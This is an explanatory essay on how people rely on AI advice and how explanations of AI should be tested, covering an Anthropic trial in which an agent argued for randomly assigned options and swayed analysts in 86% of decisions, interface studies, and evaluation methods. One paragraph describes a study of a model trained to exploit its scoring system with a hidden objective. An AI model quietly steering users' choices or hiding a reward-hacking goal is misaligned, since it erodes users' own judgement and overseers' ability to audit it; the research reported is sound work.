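Expertise helps less when nobody can check the answer at the time of the decision. Forensic psychiatrists, who assess for the courts how dangerous a person is, already use scoring scales, and Starke and colleagues expect them to use AI predictions in a similar way. They cite a review of 68 studies in which the nine most widely used tools for predicting violence and crime had a median positive predictive value of 41%, meaning that fewer than half of the people whom a typical tool classed as high-risk went on to offend. A psychiatrist who sees a high score cannot check whether the defendant will be one of them.

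In Switzerland, two experts interview the defendant separately, which limits the effect of one person's bias. If both experts saw the same AI prediction before forming a view, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

### Analysts working with an agent

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial of experienced analysts in October 2026. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent they tested. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the 61 participants had experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out whether one thing causes another. Fifty worked with the agent and 11 chose to work without an agent.

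The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a farm advice programme. They had to decide how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

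For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to abandon it if the evidence supported the other option. The researchers did not tell the analysts about these assigned preferences.

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. An option was therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it (86%) than when the agent favoured the alternative (14%). The analysts followed the agent most often on how to measure productivity (92%) and how to weight the data (90%), and somewhat less often on the method of comparison (82%) and which farms to cover (81%), according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

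Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. By chance, their preferences should have matched the agent's about half the time, so these analysts probably ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time. That is less than the overall 86%, which suggests that having a view beforehand made them slightly less likely to follow the agent. The researchers did not randomly assign analysts to state a preference, however, and those who did may have been more confident or experienced.

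The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which was the advice the cooperative would receive. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports statistical tests for a broader measure that also included recommendations to prolong the programme. The effect was significant in the unadjusted analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values, and neither would be significant.

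Herdağdelen and colleagues think the final recommendation depended mostly on the calculated results. The programme had to raise productivity by 3–4% to be worth expanding, and by this stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with that threshold. But as Obozrevatel points out, the agent's earlier advice could have influenced the estimate. An analyst can apply the threshold independently and still be using an estimate that depends on four choices the agent favoured.

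**Awareness.** When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% said that the arguments came from the agent. The rest may still have been aware of its influence, because people asked to justify a method normally give their reasons without saying where they first heard them.

In a later questionnaire, 52% of respondents considered the final recommendation more their own judgement than the agent's. Yet the agent had influenced their decisions about as much as it had influenced those of analysts who acknowledged its leading role. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

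The analysts who used the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who didn't. Those 11 had chosen to work without the agent and had less experience on average, so the trial can't show how much of either difference the agent caused. It does suggest that an analyst could follow an agent too readily and still do better work than she would alone.

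UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered one task and that the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences so that they could measure the effect. An agent that described both options neutrally might have had much less influence. The 86% therefore shows how much an agent that persistently favours one option can sway analysts, but it doesn't estimate how often they follow an agent in ordinary work.

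### When no option is wrong

None of the agent's advice in this trial was wrong, so following it doesn't count as overreliance. TecnoAndroid also objects to reading the 86% as a failure, because someone who follows a convincing and methodologically sound argument hasn't necessarily given up their independence. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios don't apply here, because calculating them requires knowing whether the person or the AI was right at the start.

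The coin toss contained no information about the farms, so any tendency to follow it must have come from the agent's influence. The researchers could measure that influence without knowing the right answer, but they couldn't tell whether it left anyone worse off. If two methods are equally good, choosing between them because of an agent's argument is no worse than choosing by habit.

The choice matters more when the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the programme clears the threshold if productivity means harvest per hectare and misses it if productivity means harvest per unit of cost. Analysts working independently would probably split between the two, and the cooperative could see from their disagreement that the result depends on the definition. If they all used an agent that tended to choose the same definition, most of them would reach the same conclusion, and the result would look solid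 to the cooperative even though each analyst had made a defensible choice.

An acceptable option can also be wrong for a particular user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what it costs to take 50 children and six adults to an aquarium. The agent finds a price on the aquarium's website, and the teacher confirms that it matches the site. She doesn't know that the agent assumed all the children lived in the state, and she has to pay a surcharge when they arrive.

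Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call an answer "task-valid" if it satisfies the request as written and "user-valid" if it also suits the person's circumstances. The aquarium price was task-valid but not user-valid. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, because the request left out information the agent needed, which the teacher had but didn't know was relevant.

A person can check a single recommendation by comparing it with the evidence. To check an agent's finished work, she also has to work out which choices the agent made and what else it could have done. Agents could ask about every unclear point, but they would constantly interrupt people during a long task. Two groups of researchers have instead tried showing people the choices an agent made without asking them.

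### Showing the analyses an agent didn't run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display they call an Agentic Path Map. It lists several defensible ways to do the same analysis, with the choices behind each one and its result. Users can see at a glance whether leaving out a variable or using a different statistical model changes the answer.

They recruited 48 people, mainly through their university, who knew some statistics but could not have built such a comparison themselves. These were novice analysts, unlike the participants in Anthropic's trial. Each session lasted an hour and paid $50.

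Participants considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. Expert analysts had already specified several valid ways to answer each question. The results ranged from positive to negative, so two people who each saw only one result could get opposite impressions.

For each question, participants first marked what they thought the relationship was and how sure they were. They then saw results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and marked their beliefs again. For one question they saw only one of nine analyses, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the middle and the highest) or all nine.

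The main measure was the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (displayed result − initial belief)*

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the result, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose an analyst expects an effect of 2 and the agent's analysis gives 10. If her final estimate is 6, the weight is (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.5. When people saw several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight they gave to the extreme result they had moved towards.

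| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Range given by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result (standardised) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the range people considered plausible (share of the scale) | +0.02 | −0.02 to 0.05 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 seconds |
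| Effort due to the task's complexity (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Effort due to the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Productive effort, as in learning (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

A fall of 0.28 would leave the analyst in the example at about 3.8 instead of 6. People took a little over two minutes longer, and the task was moderately harder. The extra time would be small for a job like the cooperative's, which took the analysts with an agent over an hour. The evidence that people also thought more productively is weak, because the range for that measure includes zero.

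Part of the benefit of seeing several analyses comes from the study's design. The single analysis was always extreme, so anyone who took it seriously moved towards an extreme. A real agent would often return a result nearer the middle, which would mislead people less. People who saw several analyses also had more evidence, which always included the middle result. They could have moved towards that result without understanding any of the choices behind the analyses, and five participants said they had anchored on it.

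The display corrected people's final beliefs much more clearly than it changed how sure they were. Learning that equally defensible analyses point in opposite directions is a good reason to consider a wider range of answers plausible, but on average that range barely grew.

When the researchers asked what people would try next, only six suggested a specific change, such as a different statistical model or another variable to control for. Ten more wanted to change the model or the variables but named no alternative. It therefore seems unrealistic to expect users, at least novices, to read through an agent's work and think of the alternatives themselves.

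Seeing nine alternative analyses instead of three made no clear difference on any measure. This is convenient because the number of possible analyses grows quickly, and a display can show only a few of them. The cooperative's four decisions, with two options each, allow 16 combinations, and ten such decisions would allow 1,024. Whoever picks which analyses to show will influence what people conclude. If the agent picks them, it could present three that all share its most questionable assumption.

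Showing alternatives also makes it easier to choose a convenient one. Two participants warned about p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result), and another said they had picked the analysis closest to their own beliefs. An agent that runs all 16 analyses for the cooperative would help an honest analyst see how fragile the result is, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest one to find the version the client wants.

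### Showing decisions while the agent is working

A path map appears once an agent has finished its work, but *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers the time when it is still running. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten of them often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but they generally found its running record hard to follow. One said they couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and "basically" trusted it.

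The team built Sidecar, a chat window that sits beside the agent. A language model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user's request did not specify, along with ideas worth exploring. For example, if someone asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for calculating the number of dishes. The user can use Sidecar to ask questions or draft the next instruction, but it cannot change the agent's work.

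Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. They then rated both experiences on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Median rating or time | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
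| Felt that their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Length of each wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |

Like a waiting design, Sidecar gives people something to think about before the result arrives. The 30-second delay in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment added waiting time. People already have to wait for an agent, so Sidecar added effort without making the waits longer. With Sidecar, people also spent less of that time in other browser tabs (13% compared with 35%).

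With Sidecar, six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised it was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

These reports are promising, but Pu and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted an agent's unsuitable decisions, or whether the finished work was better. People can consider more alternatives and still go along with the agent. The comparison condition offered no extra help, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ratings came from listing the agent's decisions and how much from having a second chatbot to talk to. Five participants said that novelty contributed to their engagement.

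Sidecar may also shift users' over-reliance from the agent to Sidecar itself. Many participants described paying more attention to it than to the agent's code. If its language model misses an important decision, a user who has stopped reading the code may assume all is well because Sidecar reported nothing. Skitka's students made this kind of omission error when their monitoring aid failed to report an event.

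### What expertise protects against

Experts can recognise a method that doesn't fit the data or a drug that would be unsafe for a patient, if they check. This knowledge helped Anthropic's analysts less because both options were sound, so there was no mistake to find. The analysts needed to ask whether they would have chosen the same method if the agent had argued for the other one, and technical skill doesn't lead people to ask that.

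Experts can also apply their expertise only to decisions they see. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, in which an automated classifier attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. That can be a sensible division of labour in programming, but in data analysis a detail such as how to weight the farms can change the conclusion, and an analyst who has left it to the agent may not realise that there was a choice to make.

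Expertise in one part of a task can make someone less inclined to examine another. A designer in Pu and colleagues' study dismissed accurate warnings about an algorithm because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. She wanted to know where the agent's spacing and fonts had come from, which she was qualified to judge.

Experts also cannot rely on noticing when an AI has influenced them. In a May 2026 essay in The Transmitter, a researcher recalls a colleague who did not feel "beholden" to an AI's comments, and admits to judging AI's influence on their own writing the same way, by whether they feel influenced. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who considered the recommendation their own had followed the agent about as much as the other analysts had.

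An analyst could write down her choice of method and her reasons before opening the agent, then compare them with what she did. This would be a better test of the agent's influence than her own feeling about it. The record would not stop the agent from changing her mind, as happened in 60% of disagreements, but it would show her where it did. Few researchers yet have settled habits of working with agents that they would need to change. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that only 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed early that year had taken up coding agents.

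## How should explanations be tested with their users?

The analysts in Anthropic's trial could not reliably tell how much the agent had influenced them, and a loan officer may be no better at judging whether an explanation has helped her, so researchers need to test whether it has. Tests of the same explanation can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whose need it should meet, what task people do, what the researchers measure, and what they compare the explanation with.

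### Starting with people's questions

Developers often choose an explanation because they have a method for producing it. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) looked instead at what users ask. They listed questions that existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know. The interviews yielded 170 questions, of which the list already covered 124. The team used some of the others to extend the list.

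The resulting question bank has nine main types of question. A follow-up, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matches each type with explanations that can answer it. The table applies their scheme to the café owner's loan:

| Type | What the loan officer might ask | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why does the model recommend refusal? | The inputs that weighed most, or similar cases with the same result |
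| Why not | Why didn't it recommend approval? | The features that stood in the way, or typical approved cases |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much could her income rise before the answer changed? | The range of inputs that gives the same result |
| What if | What if she borrowed €10,000 instead? | The model's output for the changed application |
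| How | What does the model consider in general? | The model's overall weights or rules |
| Performance | How often is it wrong about small businesses? | Accuracy figures and known limitations |
| Data | Which borrowers did it learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What should I do with this score? | The purpose of the score and how to use it |

Whether an answer is good also depends on why the user asked. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users can do nothing about bad weather, but they might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. An explanation that doesn't distinguish between these causes is of little use to them, however accurately it describes the model.

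Interviewees often ranked questions about single predictions highest. Users tended to ask these questions when a prediction surprised them, and often wanted to know why the system hadn't predicted what they expected. A designer of a tool for managing sales stock complained that a feature-based explanation might attribute poor expected sales to a boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better. Interviewees often ranked questions about performance last, partly because designers doubted that lay users could interpret accuracy figures. But the interviewees all worked for one company and were reporting other people's questions.

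In the 2021 follow-up, nine doctors and research nurses were to use an AI that predicts a patient's risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The researchers asked what they would want to know about it, why, and what a good answer would look like. The participants came up with 54 questions, three to 12 each. One participant, who had worked with AI a good deal, asked what a patient's main risk factors were, what had worked for similar patients, and which medical conditions the training data covered. She wanted to know the model's limits so that she could decide when to rely on her own experience.

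An explanation can answer someone's question fully without improving their decision. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's weights knew exactly how it worked, but they corrected its worst mistake less than people who hadn't seen the weights. The question bank can help a team choose which explanations to test, but it can't replace testing them with users.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

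Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide tests into three levels:

- **Application-grounded.** The intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation, and the researchers see whether they make fewer errors.
- **Human-grounded.** Lay people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out which change in the input would alter it.
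- **Functionally-grounded.** Nobody takes part. The researchers calculate a score, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions.

Tests further down the list cost less, but their results are weaker evidence about real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think calculated scores are most appropriate for kinds of explanation that have already done well in tests with people. They also accept these scores when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. For tests on real tasks, they recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people, which shows how much a good explanation could achieve.

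A calculated score can easily miss what matters to the user. Suppose a counterfactual explanation scores higher the fewer inputs it changes. "€4,000 less debt" and "€40,000 less debt" both change one input, so they score the same, but the café owner may be able to manage only the first.

The simpler levels of testing are useful only if their results predict how explanations perform in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether they do. They proposed a large table showing how well each explanation method performs on each real task, so that researchers could look for patterns. Every cell would need its own experiment, and such experiments are scarce. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers rarely test explanations of language-processing models in real applications, because each test takes time and applies to only one use.

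Calculated scores are useful before a study with people, for checking that the explanation is faithful to the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that most researchers don't check this thoroughly. If an explanation doesn't reflect the model, any benefit may be a placebo effect, in which people respond to having an explanation regardless of what it contains.

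### Predicting the AI or making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it stood for. The study used photographs of food and a simulated AI, as did the meal experiment on cognitive forcing a year later. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right on 18 of 24 photographs. It explained its answer with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

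In the proxy task, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. The AI's advice came with one kind of explanation in the first half of the session and the other kind in the second half for 65 of them, while 19 had the advice without explanations and 18 had no AI.

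| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made the decision themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But the decision-makers caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals, so choosing the explanation they preferred would have made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

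Predictive accuracy was the same for both explanations, so it did not reveal this difference. Ratings from the proxy task favoured the explanation that later protected people better, but nothing in the study suggests this was more than luck. The team repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the tasks required different amounts of effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output from it, and 61% of those who did this task said the ingredient list took more thought than the photographs. Someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. The researchers suspect that people did this more often with the list, and that its difficulty may have made the AI seem more competent, but they measured neither. A simpler possibility is that the photographs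 made the AI's errors easier to see. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, it showed pictures of fries.

The team also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them, so that thinking aloud worked as a cognitive forcing function. Although these participants may simply have different preferences from online workers, the researchers' concern is sensible. Thinking aloud helps show what confuses people, but it is a poor way to measure how much they rely on advice.

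Researchers can record behaviour without asking people to talk. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and gave 77 people from two universities three tasks: a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They measured overreliance by how far the false information affected the finished work, and used a browser extension to log clicks, scrolling, typing and copying.

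People who relied on the chatbot too much often skipped the task description, copied whole passages and kept going back to its answers. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false information. People who relied on it less read the task first and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, so making everyone read the task first might change nothing. But logs of this behaviour could also show whether people opened an explanation, which can't be determined from a final score.

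### Comparisons that create or hide an effect

Buçinca and colleagues' study of fat content included two comparison groups that many studies leave out. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with AI advice alone and 74% with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have appeared to raise accuracy by 28 percentage points, even though 22 of those points came with the advice.

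A study without an unaided group can't show whether the advice did harm. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. An unaided group can also show that people can't do the task. The question about fat had two possible answers, so the unaided group, who got 46% right, did no better than guessing.

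**The share of wrong advice.** Researchers often make the AI wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, because a realistic error rate would give them too few mistakes to study. This can change which design looks better overall. With the figures for fat content, the similar meals do better than the ingredient list if the AI is wrong more than about 17% of the time, and worse if it is wrong less often. This calculation is only an illustration, since the difference between the designs when the advice is right could be due to chance. It also assumes that people behave the same at any error rate. People who meet a mistake every few minutes may stay more alert than people who meet one a week, so a test with many mistakes can make an explanation look more useful than it would be at work.

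Results from small groups vary a lot by chance, so a small study can easily miss a real benefit. If it does find a significant benefit, it will tend to overestimate its size, because only a large difference could have reached significance. The advantage of explanations over advice alone in the fat-content study depends on 19 people in the second group. The published statistics also imply that this test treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although only 84 people gave them. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of .02 suggests.

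Those participants earned $5 however well they did. When nothing depends on the answer, people have little reason to read an explanation, so a good one may appear useless. High stakes in a quiet laboratory can make an explanation seem more useful than it would be at work, because people who check everything in the laboratory may not do so at the end of a busy shift.

The sessions lasted ten minutes on average, and even Liu and colleagues' took only an hour and a half. A single session can exaggerate the benefit of an explanation if people read it because it is new and ignore it a month later, or miss a benefit if people need weeks to learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

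Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included novices. Testing with novices can make an explanation seem more or less useful than it would be for professionals. The explanation may help novices by supplying a fact that any professional knows, or mislead them with a bad reason that a professional would spot.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies that avoid all these faults are expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing participants with language models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions.

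In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) extended this to 14 models that can process images as well as text, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and to adapted versions of five human studies. They tested whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people had, without expecting them to match people's actual scores. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

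| What people did in the original study | What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to predict blood alcohol levels | Two kinds of explanation and none | 0.71 |
| Predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 | Highlighted inputs, similar cases and no AI | 0.67 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | Five kinds of explanation and none | 0.76 |
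| Improved a model by changing its training data (healthcare professionals) | Three sets of explanations | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to make changes to get a loan | Smaller and larger changes | 0.51 |

The last figure shows only that the models, like people, were less willing to make larger changes. The team didn't compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the studies compare only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, and a random order would score 0.5 or better half the time. In the income task, people did best with similar cases, next best with no AI and worst with highlighted inputs. Only four of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly, and most of the rest swapped two adjacent conditions. If a model swapped the last two, a developer who trusted it would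 conclude that highlighting helps, when people actually did worse with it than with no AI.

The ranking from tests with people isn't always reliable either. In the study of blood alcohol, the three groups scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so their order may be partly due to chance.

Kenny and colleagues also tested reliance on a second task, identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The models were already so accurate without help that advice from a classifier that was about 62.5% accurate could add little. A model that already answers correctly can't stand in for a person whom wrong advice might mislead, and this problem will affect more tasks as models improve. The team moved the biography task to an appendix and based its main analysis on the income task, although another passage of the appendix describes averaging the two.

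The income task also had no advice-only condition, as acknowledged in the appendix, so its results can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

A more basic reason to doubt that models can predict overreliance is that people often accept wrong advice because they don't bother to check it. The prompts for the income task required every model to set out its reasoning step by step, much as Buçinca and colleagues' students had to think aloud. The models' responses may therefore show how well an explanation works for an attentive reader, but they can't be used to estimate how many readers will be attentive.

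The models agreed with people more often where the differences between conditions were large. A small pilot with people would probably detect those differences too. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to help shortlist explanations before testing them with people. This seems reasonable, since the models might, for instance, reveal that an explanation is ambiguous.

Language models can also rate explanations directly. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared them with 38 people, mostly researchers and students, as judges. But even a model that perfectly imitated people's ratings would have favoured the ingredient list in the fat-content study.

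### A study plan for a triage nurse

A triage nurse decides how urgently each patient arriving at an emergency department needs a doctor. Suppose a hospital has software that recommends an urgency level from 1 (immediately) to 5 (can wait), and wants to know whether the software should also explain its recommendations. The software and figures in this example are invented.

The hospital first asks roughly ten nurses what they would want to know when they see a recommendation. Suppose the most common question is "Why isn't this patient more urgent?" This is a "why not" question, so the explanation should give the reading that would have made the patient more urgent. It could say, "Level 4. An oxygen level below 94% would make this level 3. Reading used: 97%, taken at 14:05." A nurse can check this against the record, and may find a newer reading of 91%.

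The participants are practising triage nurses, and the cases are records of past patients, because deliberately exposing real patients to bad advice would be unethical. A panel of senior clinicians decides the correct triage level for each patient in advance. The nurses work under a time limit, with interruptions. The wrong recommendations are mistakes the software actually made, because mistakes written for the study might happen to be the ones that the explanation exposes. They appear at the software's actual error rate, say 10%.

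The hospital assigns each nurse at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the nurses see | Why the group is there |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The patient's record | To show how many of the software's mistakes nurses would avoid without it |
| Advice alone | The record and the recommended level | To separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation |
| Explanation | The record, the level and the explanation | To test the explanation |
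| Sham explanation | The record, the level and an equally long text about a reading that hardly affected it | To test for a placebo effect |

Each nurse assesses 120 patients, 40 in each of three sessions spread over six weeks, so that the hospital can see whether the effect fades. The advice is wrong for 12 of these patients.

The main measure is the error recovery rate. Suppose it is 40% with advice alone and the hospital hopes for 55% with the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 170 independent judgements of wrong advice per group. Judgements by the same nurse are not independent, and if they correlate at 0.2, the number rises to about 540, or 45 nurses per group. The four groups would need 180 nurses in all, so several hospitals would have to take part. Without the sham group, the study would need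 45 fewer nurses, but nobody could tell whether the content of the explanation mattered.

The researchers also record how often nurses agree with correct advice, how long they spend on each patient, and whether they open the readings that the explanation mentions. They count overestimates of urgency separately from underestimates, because underestimates are usually more dangerous. The nurses rate trust and usefulness after the last patient.

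Before the study starts, the hospital writes down which results would count against the explanation:

- **Too few mistakes caught.** If the error recovery rate is the same as with advice alone, the 95% range for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. That would rule out the 15 points the hospital hoped for. A range that included both zero and 15 would leave the question open.
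- **Too much good advice rejected.** With an error rate of 10%, a gain of 15 points in error recovery means 1.5 more right decisions per 100 patients. A fall of about 1.7 points in agreement with right advice would cancel it. The hospital might still accept that exchange if fewer urgent patients were left waiting.
- **The sham does as well.** The nurses would then be responding to the presence of an explanation, and a faithful one would be no better than an irrelevant one.
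- **Too much time.** An extra 20 seconds per patient adds up to more than half an hour of a nurse's time for every 100 patients.

Even if the explanation passes on all four counts, unaided nurses could still decide correctly more often in cases the software gets wrong. The explanation would then have undone only part of the harm done by the wrong advice, and the hospital would have to decide whether the benefit of the software's correct recommendations outweighs the harm that remains.

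## Should explanations describe the model or the social setting of the decision?

The explanation in the triage example describes how the software works, by saying that an oxygen level below 94% would have made the patient more urgent. A nurse might learn more from a note that two colleagues overruled the software last week because a sensor on the ward was reading too high. That note describes the people and circumstances around the software. Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation to build. The disagreement is hard to follow because they use the word "social" both for explanations that suit the listener and for explanations that describe what other people decided.

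### The case for describing the model

People can't reliably find or contest an error without an accurate account of how the model produced its output. If a bank refuses the café owner a loan because the model counted one of her debts twice, she won't discover the mistake from a description of how loan officers work.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision has serious consequences, developers should replace black box models with inherently interpretable ones instead of explaining them. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An inherently interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points.

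Rudin mainly objects that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every respect, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation method reproduces a loan model's answer in 90 cases out of 100, then in the other ten a loan officer reads reasons that would have led to a different answer from the model's. Even where the answers agree, the explanation may rely on inputs that the model didn't use.

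Rudin uses COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, to illustrate the problem. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a simpler model, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that the approximation may have given race a role only because it failed to capture how the score depends on age and criminal history, but neither side can inspect the COMPAS calculation to check.

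Rudin thinks that black boxes, usually defended as more accurate, are often no more accurate than interpretable models when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. On records from Broward County in Florida, three rules predicted re-arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 factors. The rules predict re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can check these rules against his own record and object that a court shouldn't hold his age and sex against him.

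Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. This is plausible for loans and re-arrest, but it is less useful for language models, because no short list of rules can do what they do. A language model's written rationale is not a substitute for a simple model, since it often omits what produced the answer.

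### Do the internals help people find faults?

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, gives an example from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. Rudin reports that the model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. An interpretable model might have prevented this mistake or made it easier to correct, but people noticed it without seeing inside the model, by comparing its output with other evidence.

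The pneumonia and apartment models are better examples of what the internals can add, because people found faults in both by inspecting them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Because the successful teams had access to both the internals and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the internals alone contributed.

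All these people were inspecting a model and had time and a reason to look for faults. Seeing the apartment model's weights didn't help people catch its worst mistake while they were busy pricing apartments. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for the bank's model inspectors than for a loan officer with a queue of applications.

### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) starts from how people explain things to each other. He complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists have studied the question at length. He concludes from their work that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

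*Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, phrases a contrastive question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. If the café owner asks why the bank refused her, the answer she needs depends on whether she wants to know why it didn't approve the loan, why it approved the baker next door instead, or why it lent to her two years ago but won't now.

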